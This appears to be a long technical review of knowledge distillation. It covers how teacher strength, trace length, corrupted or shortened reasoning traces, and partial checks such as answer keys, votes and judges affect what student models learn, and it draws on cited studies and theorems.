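In all 30 pairs, the student did better with the teacher than without one, and the average gain rose from 9% with the weakest teacher to 40% with the strongest. Students ended about level with each of the four teachers in between. They closed only about two thirds of the gap to the strongest teacher, but its lead was large enough that they still gained the most from it.

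The last two teachers in the table are foundation models pretrained on large collections of jets. An earlier study had credited pretraining for its better student, but its pretrained teacher was also stronger. To separate the effects of pretraining and strength, Agarwal and colleagues averaged three L-GATr-slim networks into a teacher without pretraining that was about as strong as OmniLearned-S. Its students did about as well as those of OmniLearned-S. Sharing an architecture with the teacher didn't change the order either.

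ParT was slightly weaker than the average student trained without a teacher, yet every student it taught outperformed it. These students also had the true labels, which corrected some of ParT's errors. Its soft labels probably also kept them from becoming overconfident, as equal probabilities for every class did in Mason-Williams and colleagues' photograph experiments. A developer without true labels shouldn't expect the same result from a weak teacher.

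The researchers then shrank two of the students. A plain 1,200-parameter Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, gained nothing from any of the three teachers. Its rejection was 115 without a teacher and between 111 and 113 with one, and distillation brought its predictions no closer to the strongest teacher's. But the rejection of an 1,800-parameter version of L-GATr-slim rose from 358 without a teacher to 416 with the strongest one, which put it ahead of the 2.1-million-parameter ParT teacher.

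The two students differ mostly in design. L-GATr-slim has the symmetries of special relativity built in, so it doesn't have to learn them, and even without a teacher its smallest version performs about as well as a Transformer with 84,000 parameters. Parameter counts can also mislead within a single design. An L-GATr-slim with 41,000 parameters but only one layer-like block rose only from 112 to 126 with the strongest teacher, though that figure comes from a single run.

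Better teachers also passed on fewer mistakes. The counts below show how many background jets the students wrongly accepted in total across the five designs.

| | Weakest teacher (ParT) | Strongest teacher (ParT, pretrained) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes where the teacher was right | 850 → 426 | 1,426 → 608 |
| Mistakes where the teacher was wrong | 1,648 → 1,864 | 1,072 → 1,176 |
| Mistakes removed for each one added | about 2 | about 8 |

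The added mistakes were specific to the teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had accepted it. Distillation also hurt students on the top-quark jets the teacher was least sure about. The teacher mistook about half of these for background, and students without a teacher did better on them.

This is one task with two possible answers, and every student had true labels. A teacher that gives one probability per jet is also easier to imitate than one that writes several pages of mathematics.

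### Moderate or very strong reasoning models

Many recent language models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the final answer, and developers train smaller models on these traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested which traces suit which students. They trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each model's scores over five tests. They compared long traces, which contain many revisions and alternative attempts, with short ones from a model of the same size. They also compared a teacher with 72 billion parameters with one that had 3 billion.

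| Student (Qwen2.5) | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The researchers kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved correctly. The small students did worse on long traces even though the answers were right, so the difference came from how the teachers wrote.

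Li, Yue and colleagues conclude that models of up to 3 billion parameters learn better from short traces and from small teachers. Their results support the claim about short traces better than the claim about small teachers. The 3B student did about equally well with the 72B teacher and with the 3B teacher, which was a copy of itself. A Llama model of similar size did slightly better with the large teacher. Gaps of less than a point mean little, because a single question on AIME, the hardest of the five tests, moves the average by 0.7 points.

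Mixing solutions worked better than using only one kind. The 3B student scored 45.9 when a fifth of the solutions were long and the rest short, and 45.8 when a fifth came from the large teacher and the rest from the small one.

Training on long traces can make a model worse partly because it sees too few of them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model. With 8,000 traces, even a 14B model fell from 50% to 45%, but with 16,000 it rose well above its starting score. A 1.5B model needed 32,000 to recover. Two of the smallest models had still not recovered after 220,000 traces. A 0.5B model had fallen from 14% to 11%, and a 1B model from 24% to 15%.

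The students seem to pick up the style of a long trace before its substance. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of answers in which Qwen models rechecked their own work rose from under 5% to about 75%. In the models Luo and colleagues examined, such answers were about 2,000 tokens longer, and each extra step can introduce an error. On simple arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, a 7B model's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy dropped by 30%. Li, Yue and colleagues used 7,500 problems, about the amount at which accuracy drops most, so their results may make long traces look worse than they would with more data.

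In a larger comparison, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) paired 11 teachers with five students and found that neither a teacher's own score nor its size predicted the student's result well. The average rank correlation with the student's result was 0.23 for the teacher's score and 0.01 for its size, where 1 would mean the same order. The smallest student did best with the 8B teacher, scoring 34.2, but only 29.6 with the 671B DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3 itself, compared with 82.5 for the 8B teacher, but every student scored 11 to 14 points lower with it than with that student's best teacher.

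Yang and colleagues suggest that a good trace is unfamiliar but still within reach. They measure this with the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log q_k}$$

$q_k$ is the probability that the untrained student gives to the trace's $k$th token, and the rank is the token's position in the student's list of likely next tokens. A lower ratio is better. If every token were the student's first choice with a probability of 0.8, the ratio would be 1/0.22, or about 4.5, and the student would have little to learn. If every token were its second choice with a probability of 0.1, the ratio would be 2/2.3, or about 0.9. If every token ranked 300th with a probability of 0.0001, the ratio would be 100/9.2, or about 11.

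The ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results, the best of the 13 measures compared, although each correlation was calculated from only 11 teachers. In a separate test, the researchers used the ratio to choose one of six teachers for each of five students, based on 200 traces from each teacher. The chosen teacher was the best for three students and the second best for the other two. But it was Qwen-3-30B-Thinking every time, which also had the highest test score of its own, so choosing by the teachers' test scores would have led to the same first choice.

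Developers may also be able to adjust a teacher instead of replacing it. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes work on interpolated teachers, which are shifted away from long reasoning by varying degrees. It reports that students typically do best with an intermediate setting.

### Features the student cannot represent

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) offers a theory of how a good teacher can harm its student. It studies image classifiers that must withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer. The performance of these classifiers on new images often peaks during training and then declines. Some teachers prevent this decline, while others that are equally robust speed it up.

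The researchers first trained 60 networks of each architecture in different ways and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for a much larger one. The larger network could evidently learn most of the images that MobileNet-V2 could not.

Their mathematical model reduces this to two features. Most training images contain a feature that both teacher and student can use, while a few contain a different one that the student cannot represent. The rest of each image is random noise. If the teacher assigns probability $p$ to the correct class and the student assigns it $q$, the gradient on the student's score for that class is $q - p$ at temperature 1, as in the eye photograph example.

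On an image with the second feature, the student cannot use the feature and starts near $q = 0.5$. If the teacher cannot use it either, then $p = 0.5$, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher can use it, $p$ might be 0.99, which makes the gradient −0.49, and training keeps pushing the student towards the right answer. Only the noise in the image can raise the student's score, so the student memorises the noise. Lee and Chung prove that the memorised noise eventually outweighs the feature the student had learned properly, and the student fails on new images. A true label has the same effect, because it sets $p = 1$.

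Something similar could happen in the medical experiment by Zhang and colleagues if a specialist model diagnosed a disease from details too fine for the student to see. The student might then learn to associate the disease with an accidental feature of those photographs, such as the lighting.

In experiments on real images, a teacher's uncertainty about the unlearnable images was a strong indicator of how robust its student would be. This may also explain why early-stopped teachers did better in Cho and Hariharan's tests, since those teachers had less time to become confident about hard images. But the proof covers only a two-layer network under adversarial training, and Lee and Chung assume that the student cannot detect the second feature. Whether language models memorise noise for the same reason is an open question.

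### Legal summaries with fewer gaps and more errors

A student can also follow its teacher in one respect and fall behind in another. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3 on summaries of 1,000 Canadian court opinions. Experts had marked the important arguments in a separate set of opinions. A language model then checked whether each student's summaries of those opinions supported, omitted or contradicted each argument.

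| | Omitted | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B student before training | 55.9% | 10.2% |
| taught by Qwen3-14B | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| taught by GPT-5-mini | 36.3% | 14.4% |
| 8B student before training | 30.0% | 11.9% |
| taught by Qwen3-14B | 17.4% | 9.1% |
| taught by GPT-5-mini | 21.1% | 10.9% |

The smallest student learned to mention much more of what its teachers mentioned, but not always accurately. Its summaries contradicted more of the marked arguments than before, and for a lawyer, a false statement about a ruling can be worse than a missing one. Part of the increase in contradictions comes from covering more arguments. Of the arguments it addressed, the share it contradicted fell from roughly a fifth to a sixth with Qwen3-14B and stayed at about a fifth with GPT-5-mini.

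The two teachers performed almost equally well, supporting 73.8% and 74.2% of the arguments. But the 0.6B student scored 62.1% when taught by Qwen3-14B and only 55.3% when taught by GPT-5-mini. Elaraby and colleagues suspect that text from the students' own model family was easier for them to learn. Summaries by human experts were the worst teaching material for the 8B student, lowering its score from 65.8% to 52.6%.

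### Comparing teachers in a small trial

None of these measures is reliable enough to choose a teacher on its own, but together they can keep a trial small.

1. Set aside test questions from the intended use and obtain reference answers for them, even if there are none for training. Record how the untrained student does on each question.

2. Have every candidate teacher answer the test questions and about 200 training prompts. The test answers give its lead, and the rank-surprisal ratio of the others indicates how well the student might follow. If traces are long and there are many candidates, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose a cheaper screen. They generate only the beginning of each trace and prefer the teacher whose opening tokens have the lowest average loss under the untrained student. This should only narrow the list, because in Yang and colleagues'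 tests, choosing by the lowest loss over whole traces worked no better than choosing the largest teacher.

3. Train a copy of the student on each of the two or three best candidates, with the same prompts and settings. Include a moderate teacher, one from the student's own family if possible, and a mixture with about a fifth of the material from the strongest.

4. Repeat this with several times as much data. Luo and colleagues' students got worse before they got better, and in the legal experiment, coverage with GPT-5-mini rose with 10 documents, dropped with 100 and partly recovered with 1,000. A single small run could eliminate the right teacher.

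5. Count the answers each student gained and lost, and keep omissions apart from false statements. Check the length of the answers too, since a sudden increase without better accuracy suggests that the student has copied only the style. For classifiers, also look at the training examples that every trained student still gets wrong, and be wary of a teacher that is very confident about them.

6. Work out whether the difference between two students is larger than chance. If exactly one of them is right on a share $u$ of $n$ test questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is at most $\sqrt{u/n}$. With 500 questions and $u$ = 20%, that is 2 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be luck. With 2,000 questions the limit is about 2 points. Training each student a second time shows how much the result varies between runs, which this formula leaves out.

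If two teachers are still too close to tell apart, the one that is cheaper to run is the better choice, because the chosen teacher still has to generate the full training set.

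## Learning from worked steps as well as answers

Some rules are nearly impossible to learn from correct answers alone but easy to learn from the steps that lead to them. Parity is a standard example. Each question is a row of 100 random zeros and ones, and the answer is whether the number of ones in 20 particular positions is odd or even. The teacher knows these positions, and the learner has to find them.

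Suppose the learner has found 19 of the 20 positions. The bit at the missing position is 1 half of the time, and when it is, it reverses the parity, so a guess based on the other 19 bits is right only half of the time. The same is true of every other set of positions except the right one. Training a neural network gradually shifts its weights in whichever direction slightly reduces the error. Here no partial solution reduces the error, so the network gets almost no signal. It would have to find the right set all at once, out of about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets.

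Now let the teacher also write the running parity, starting with the first hidden bit and adding one bit at a time. If the hidden bits begin 1, 0, 1, 1, the teacher writes odd, odd, even, odd. Every step follows the same four-row table:

| Parity so far | Next hidden bit | New parity |
|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even |
| even | 1 | odd |
| odd | 0 | odd |
| odd | 1 | even |

The learner still has to find out which bit each step uses, but it can now look for one bit at a time. A wrong position has a 50% chance of fitting any one example. After 20 examples, the chance that some wrong position still fits at any of the 20 steps is about 0.2%. A network that doesn't already know how two values combine at each step has to learn that too. It has at most about 7,000 pairs to consider, including those that use parities already written.

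The answers alone contain enough information to identify the right set. Each one rules out about half of the remaining sets, so 78 examples would be enough to find it with the same confidence. A program built for parity could treat slightly more than 100 examples as simultaneous equations and solve them almost instantly. The worked steps cut the number of examples needed by a factor of four, but for a learner that relies on gradual correction, the greater benefit is that they make an otherwise hopeless search easy.

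### The theorem on intermediate supervision

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a version of this contrast in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. In their task, the answer is the parity of a hidden half of $d$ random bits. The teacher writes the parities of pairs of these hidden bits, then of pairs of pairs, until one value is left. The learner is a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward.

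- With the steps, the network's error rate falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ after a number of updates that is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. For parity, the bound grows roughly as $(d/\varepsilon)^2$.
- Without the steps, the error rate almost certainly stays close to one half unless the number of updates is exponential in $d$.

The first result depends on the steps being small, because the bound grows exponentially with the number of earlier values that a step uses, but only polynomially with the number of steps. The proof also has to account for accumulating mistakes, because the network is trained on correct earlier steps but in use relies on its own. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. If each of 20 steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 2% of the time.

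The first result requires a very wide network and correct intermediate labels. The second covers only full gradient descent, where every update uses all the data. Other researchers have shown that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parities if the network starts from specially constructed weights.

A Transformer the size of BERT-base, a well-known language model, also showed this contrast. With 32 input bits, it had learned nothing from answers alone after two million updates, but it learned the task easily with the steps.

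Wies and colleagues then extended the result to every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided that the teacher labels each intermediate result of the calculation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these functions from answers alone. So a teacher can teach a learner more than it could learn alone when the answers come from a long calculation made of simple steps. But the teacher must know that calculation and write all of it down. A medical model that mentions red lesions and then names a disease does most of its calculation inside the network, without writing it down.

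### How many examples the steps save

Newer theorems count examples instead of updates. One appears in *CoT Information* (2025), where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace. The paper assumes a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. The learner picks any rule that reproduces both the answers and the traces it has seen. The theorem measures how quickly traces expose a rule that gives wrong answers more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. Dividing this measure by $\varepsilon$ gives the number of answer-only examples that one example with a trace is worth. This ratio is never below one, but it can equal one if the traces add no information beyond the answers.

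*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that when the learner sees traces, the number of examples it needs depends only on how varied the possible one-step rules are, not on how many steps a trace has. Earlier bounds grew with the logarithm of the trace length. When the learner sees only answers, the number of examples it needs often has to grow with the length.

There is also a limit to the saving. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that for traces of $M$ binary steps,

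$$m_{\text{answers}}(\varepsilon) \le \frac{40M}{\varepsilon}\Big(1 + m_{\text{traces}}(\varepsilon/24)\Big)$$

where each $m$ is the number of examples needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$. With 20 steps and an error of 10%, the factor in front is 8,000, so the bound is loose, but it rules out an exponential saving in examples. The proof says nothing practical about computing time, because the learner in it tries every possible trace for every example. For 20 examples of 20 steps each, that is $2^{400}$ combinations. As with parity, the large saving is in the search.

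### Copying a chatbot's style

Early attempts to train language models on a stronger model's outputs brought much smaller gains than the parity example might suggest. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better.

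The results were different on tests with known answers. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people can answer from Wikipedia.

| | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| After imitating ChatGPT broadly | 10 | 15 |
| After imitating it on similar questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 31 |

Broad imitation made both models worse on this test. It also didn't improve their general knowledge or programming, even with more data. But training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test narrowed the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT by 7 points.

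The models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also wrote one in 13% of cases before training and 81% afterwards, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expert knowledge mistook this tone for accuracy. People who choose a student model by reading its answers could make the same mistake.

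### Reasoning traces against reinforcement learning

Two years later, reasoning traces gave small models much larger gains. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) fine-tuned six open models on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek's large reasoning model. It then compared one of these students, built on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, with a copy of the same base model that had no teacher. The copy trained for more than 10,000 steps by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

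| Share solved in one attempt (%) | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, taught by DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Even the student with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o, then a leading chatbot, solved 9.3%. Compared with the 2023 conversations, DeepSeek's samples showed the working, were far more numerous, and more often covered subjects close to the tests. The base models were also stronger, so the comparison with 2023 doesn't isolate the effect of the traces.

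Other comparisons with reinforcement learning have produced conflicting results. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that training on even a small number of traces could beat reinforcement learning on the same base model. It credits the students' habit of trying several approaches and noticing when one isn't working. But in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning did better than distillation for models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's score rose from 35.6% to 45.1% with distillation and to 47.5% with reinforcement learning. Some of the distillation runs used only about 1,000 questions, which may partly explain the result.

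The student's state before training also matters. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) used reasoning traces to train six Qwen2.5 models that their developer had already trained to follow instructions. In most configurations, the students did worse on mathematics afterward. Earlier studies compared students only with one another, so they could not have detected this decline.

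Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a reliable way to score each attempt, so a learner without reference answers cannot use it, however well the method does in these comparisons. Such a learner can still use a teacher's traces, which pass on some of what the teacher learned from correct answers during its own training.

### New ability or easier sampling

Researchers disagree about whether teaching gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it had more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

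$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1%, a model would solve the question in 92% of cases if it had 256 attempts. A high pass@256 therefore shows that right answers lie within the model's range, even if it rarely gives them. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, use three imaginary questions to show that this measure and ordinary accuracy can rank two models differently:

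| | Chance of success on each question | Accuracy | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9, 0.9, 0.003 | 60% | 85% |
| Second model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning often moves a model from the second pattern towards the first. Trained models did better when given one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. By contrast, the 7B model that DeepSeek had taught stayed above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more likely.

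Kim and colleagues tested whether distillation always extends a model's range. They trained a 1.5B model on a 32B reasoning model's correct solutions, using only questions that the 1.5B model could already solve at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the original model vanished as the number of attempts grew. By contrast, DeepSeek's 1.5B student reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.7% for its base model. Kim and colleagues infer that distillation extends a model's range only when it brings new knowledge.

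Their experiment doesn't fully support that explanation. The base model solved 97% of the training questions at least once, so the selection removed only about 200 of 7,500. The two students differed much more in the amount of training data, since one learned from at most 30,000 solutions and the other from 800,000 samples. AIME 2025 also has only 30 questions, so the difference between 70.0% and 56.7% is four questions.

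Another of their experiments shows that the quality of the steps matters even when teacher and student started as the same network. Training the 1.5B model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When the solutions came from a copy trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the copy's own 74.8%. Both sets of solutions ended in correct answers, so the larger gain must have come from the steps.

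Results on medical questions give some support to the view that teaching mainly brings out existing ability. Jiang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from a model before distillation. Most of the improvement after distillation came on questions where the correct option was already among those answers. However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve.

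Part of the difficulty is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. On a question with four options, 16 guesses would include it about 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that their base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and for five of six from AIME 2024.

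In the parity example, pass@10 is 99.9% before any training, because there are only two possible answers. Teaching with running parities gives the learner an ability it entirely lacked, but would hardly change pass@10. So a flat pass@k curve doesn't prove that a learner has learned nothing new, especially when there are few possible answers.

The dispute over whether the ability was already there matters less for a learner that cannot check answers. One right answer among 256 is useless if the learner can't pick it out. Raising the chance that its first answer is right from 1% to 60% is a large gain either way.

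### Traces that lead to wrong answers

The theorems assume correct steps, but in practice students can learn from traces that end in wrong answers. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) used small reasoning models to teach larger ones. A 7B student scored 30.71% on average without a teacher and 43.77% after training only on traces with wrong answers. A 14B student scored 50.28% after training only on traces with wrong answers, 50.02% after training on all traces, and 53.53% after training only on traces with correct answers.

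A student can still learn how to break a problem into parts from a trace with a wrong final answer, because one slip near the end of a long solution can spoil the answer while leaving most steps sound. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) found something similar when weak models read a stronger model's traces without training on them. Even when the traces led to wrong answers, the weak models reached the right answer more often with some of the 12 teachers than with others.

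In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) changed a single calculation in each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions, so that they could control which steps were wrong. Their program introduced one of six typical mistakes, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried the wrong number through the rest of the solution. They varied the type and position of the mistake, the share of damaged examples, and whether the final answer was right, which gave 361 versions of the training data for a one-billion-parameter model.

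After fine-tuning on undamaged solutions, the model got 43.61% of the test questions right in at least one of two attempts. When every solution was damaged, the average fell to 13.80%, below the 21.99% the model had solved in a single attempt before fine-tuning. Mistakes in the first calculation did more harm than mistakes in the last. The most harmful combination was correct steps followed by a wrong answer, and the least harmful was wrong steps followed by the right answer. The test scores only the final answer, so this ranking may understate the damage to the model's reasoning.

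These results look much worse than those for naturally wrong traces, and the type of error may explain the difference. A teacher's own mistakes occur in different places, and many of the steps around them are right. Misra and colleagues' program damaged every solution in a version at the same point and in the same way. Systematic errors like these, or like the missing factor in Hara and Hino's model, don't cancel out over many examples. The students also differed. The 7B model came from a series with extensive mathematical training, so it probably needed less instruction in arithmetic.

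Misra and colleagues then trained each damaged model with reinforcement learning, using the true answers, and this removed nearly all the damage. Models that had started from good solutions reached 60.71%, and the average for damaged models was never more than half a point lower. A model's score after fine-tuning was almost unrelated to its score after reinforcement learning.

The initial fine-tuning still helped, since reinforcement learning without it reached only 35.00%. But eight three-line examples with false sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26", were enough to raise the final score to 69.30%. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%. Such a large difference between nearly identical starting points suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run,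 so the exact figures need some caution.

The recovery depended on thousands of questions with true answers. A learner without them would be left with the damaged model from the first stage.

### Shortened traces

Removing some of the text is another way to find out which parts of a trace matter. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 traces with correct answers from each of two large teachers. Two other models shortened the traces to between 9% and 21% of their original length on average, keeping the essential steps. The table shows overall accuracy for three students of the larger teacher, trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

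| Training material | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 52.8% | 65.7% | 86.2% |
| Shortened to about 14% | 50.6% | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| Shortened to about 9% | 50.0% | 62.1% | 81.5% |
| Answers only | 39.0% | 59.0% | 78.1% |

Full traces gave every student its highest accuracy, with both teachers and both training methods. Traces shortened to 14% of their length kept 45% to 84% of the advantage over answers alone, and the smallest student kept the most. Shortening made training 2 to 7.6 times as fast, depending on the teacher and student, and the students' own reasoning shrank by a factor of 3 to 19.

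Shorter traces might help only because they contain less to learn, so Griot and colleagues added a control. They cut off each original trace at the length of its most heavily shortened rewrite and kept the final answer. The smallest student in the table and Llama did substantially worse with these cut traces than with the rewrites. The 9B student and a 20B one did about as well with the cut traces as with the most heavily shortened rewrites. Weaker students therefore seem to need a complete sequence of steps more than strong ones do.

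All these traces led to verified answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model shortens a faulty trace. The shortened version might omit the mistaken step and make a bad conclusion look better supported.

### When nobody can check the steps

A learner that cannot check a whole solution may still be able to check a small step. Anyone can check a line of running parity against the four-row table, but few people can judge a diagnosis given straight from the symptoms. Detailed traces are therefore worth asking for, even though each added step is another chance for error. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of traces will contain at least one error.

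Checking whether a trace's stated answer matches the result it reached requires no outside knowledge. A mismatch means something is wrong, and this kind of error did the most harm in Misra and colleagues' experiment. When people can check only a few steps, the results suggest starting with the first ones. A developer with a modest supply of reference answers may gain more from using them for reinforcement learning after training on the traces than from perfecting every step in advance.

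Perfect teaching material wouldn't make the student's own steps reliable either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a model trained only on valid solutions to artificial school problems whose every step a program can check. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. This rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% with 23, and training for twice as long made no difference. The model also learned to include unnecessary steps when its teacher did. After training on solutions that all contained such steps, only 40% of its own solutions to 15-operation problems had none, compared with 99.9% after training on solutions without them.

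In the medical experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the written reasoning became less reliable as the answers improved. So a doctor who accepts an explanation because the diagnosis was right could learn something false about the disease.

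## Filtering the teacher's outputs with partial checks

A partial check catches some of a teacher's wrong answers and lets others through. Suppose a teacher is right 70% of the time, and a check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 630 right ones and 90 wrong ones pass. The trainer keeps 72% of the answers, and 87.5% of those are right.

If the check instead shares the teacher's blind spots and passes 80% of the wrong answers, the same 630 right answers pass along with 240 wrong ones. Only about 72% of the kept data is then right, which is hardly better than with no check.

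The calculation is simpler in odds. If a check passes a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, then

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\text{ after the check} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\text{ before} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The first check triples the odds from 7:3 to 7:1, and the second multiplies them by only 1.125.

| Teacher right | Check | Data kept | Right among the kept data |
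|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | passes 90% of right, 30% of wrong | 72% | 87.5% |
| 70% | passes 90% of right, 80% of wrong | 87% | 72% |
| 70% | two independent checks like the first | 59% | 95% |
| 4% | passes 90% of right, 30% of wrong | 32% | 11% |

The last row is close to a real case. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) collected research-level mathematics problems and had two open models write 220,000 reasoning traces for them. Two judges marked only 3.7% and 4.3% of the traces they examined as correct. When so few are correct, most of the answers that pass even a decent check are wrong.

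How many wrong answers a check passes depends on both its accuracy and how often it makes the same mistakes as the teacher. Suppose the teacher answers 70% of four-option questions correctly. A second model, which is right 80% of the time, answers each question itself, and the trainer keeps the teacher's answer only when the two match. If the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's, the two rarely pick the same wrong option, and 97% of the kept answers are right. If all the second model's mistakes repeat the teacher's, only 78% are right.

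### Answer keys and test runs

Comparing the final answer with a key catches nearly every wrong answer but reveals little about whether the steps are sound. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls a right answer reached by flawed reasoning a "false positive", and warns that models trained on their own approved solutions may only seem to be learning to reason. False positives are more common on multiple-choice questions because a guess is often right. For *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), researchers read a teacher's traces by hand, kept only the soundly reasoned ones, and concluded that the gain in quality has to be weighed against the loss of examples.

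Simple additional checks miss many of these traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that on the hardest of its artificial school problems, over half of the invalid traces behind correct answers passed every test of format and arithmetic. They failed only when a program checked whether each step used the right quantities. Another model, trained on traces copied from unrelated problems, answered 82% of questions correctly without writing any valid traces, so a filter that checked only final answers would have accepted all of those responses.

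Checking code by running it has a similar weakness. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a checker that extracts the program from a response and runs it, while the student trains on the whole response. A correct program followed by unrelated text passes, and the student learns the unrelated text too. In a mathematics example, the teacher correctly calculated that Heidi can paint a fifth of a wall in nine minutes, then started discussing spelling. Cutting off the response after the answer would fix these cases, but a program that passes weak tests and fails on other inputs is harder to catch.

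### Votes and judges

When there is no answer key, a trainer can ask the teacher the same question several times and keep the answers that match the most common one. This catches mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If the teacher has a 70% chance of being right on every question, the majority of five independent attempts is right about 84% of the time. But if the teacher always gets the same 70% of questions right and repeats the same mistake on each of the others, voting doesn't improve accuracy.

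Asking different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

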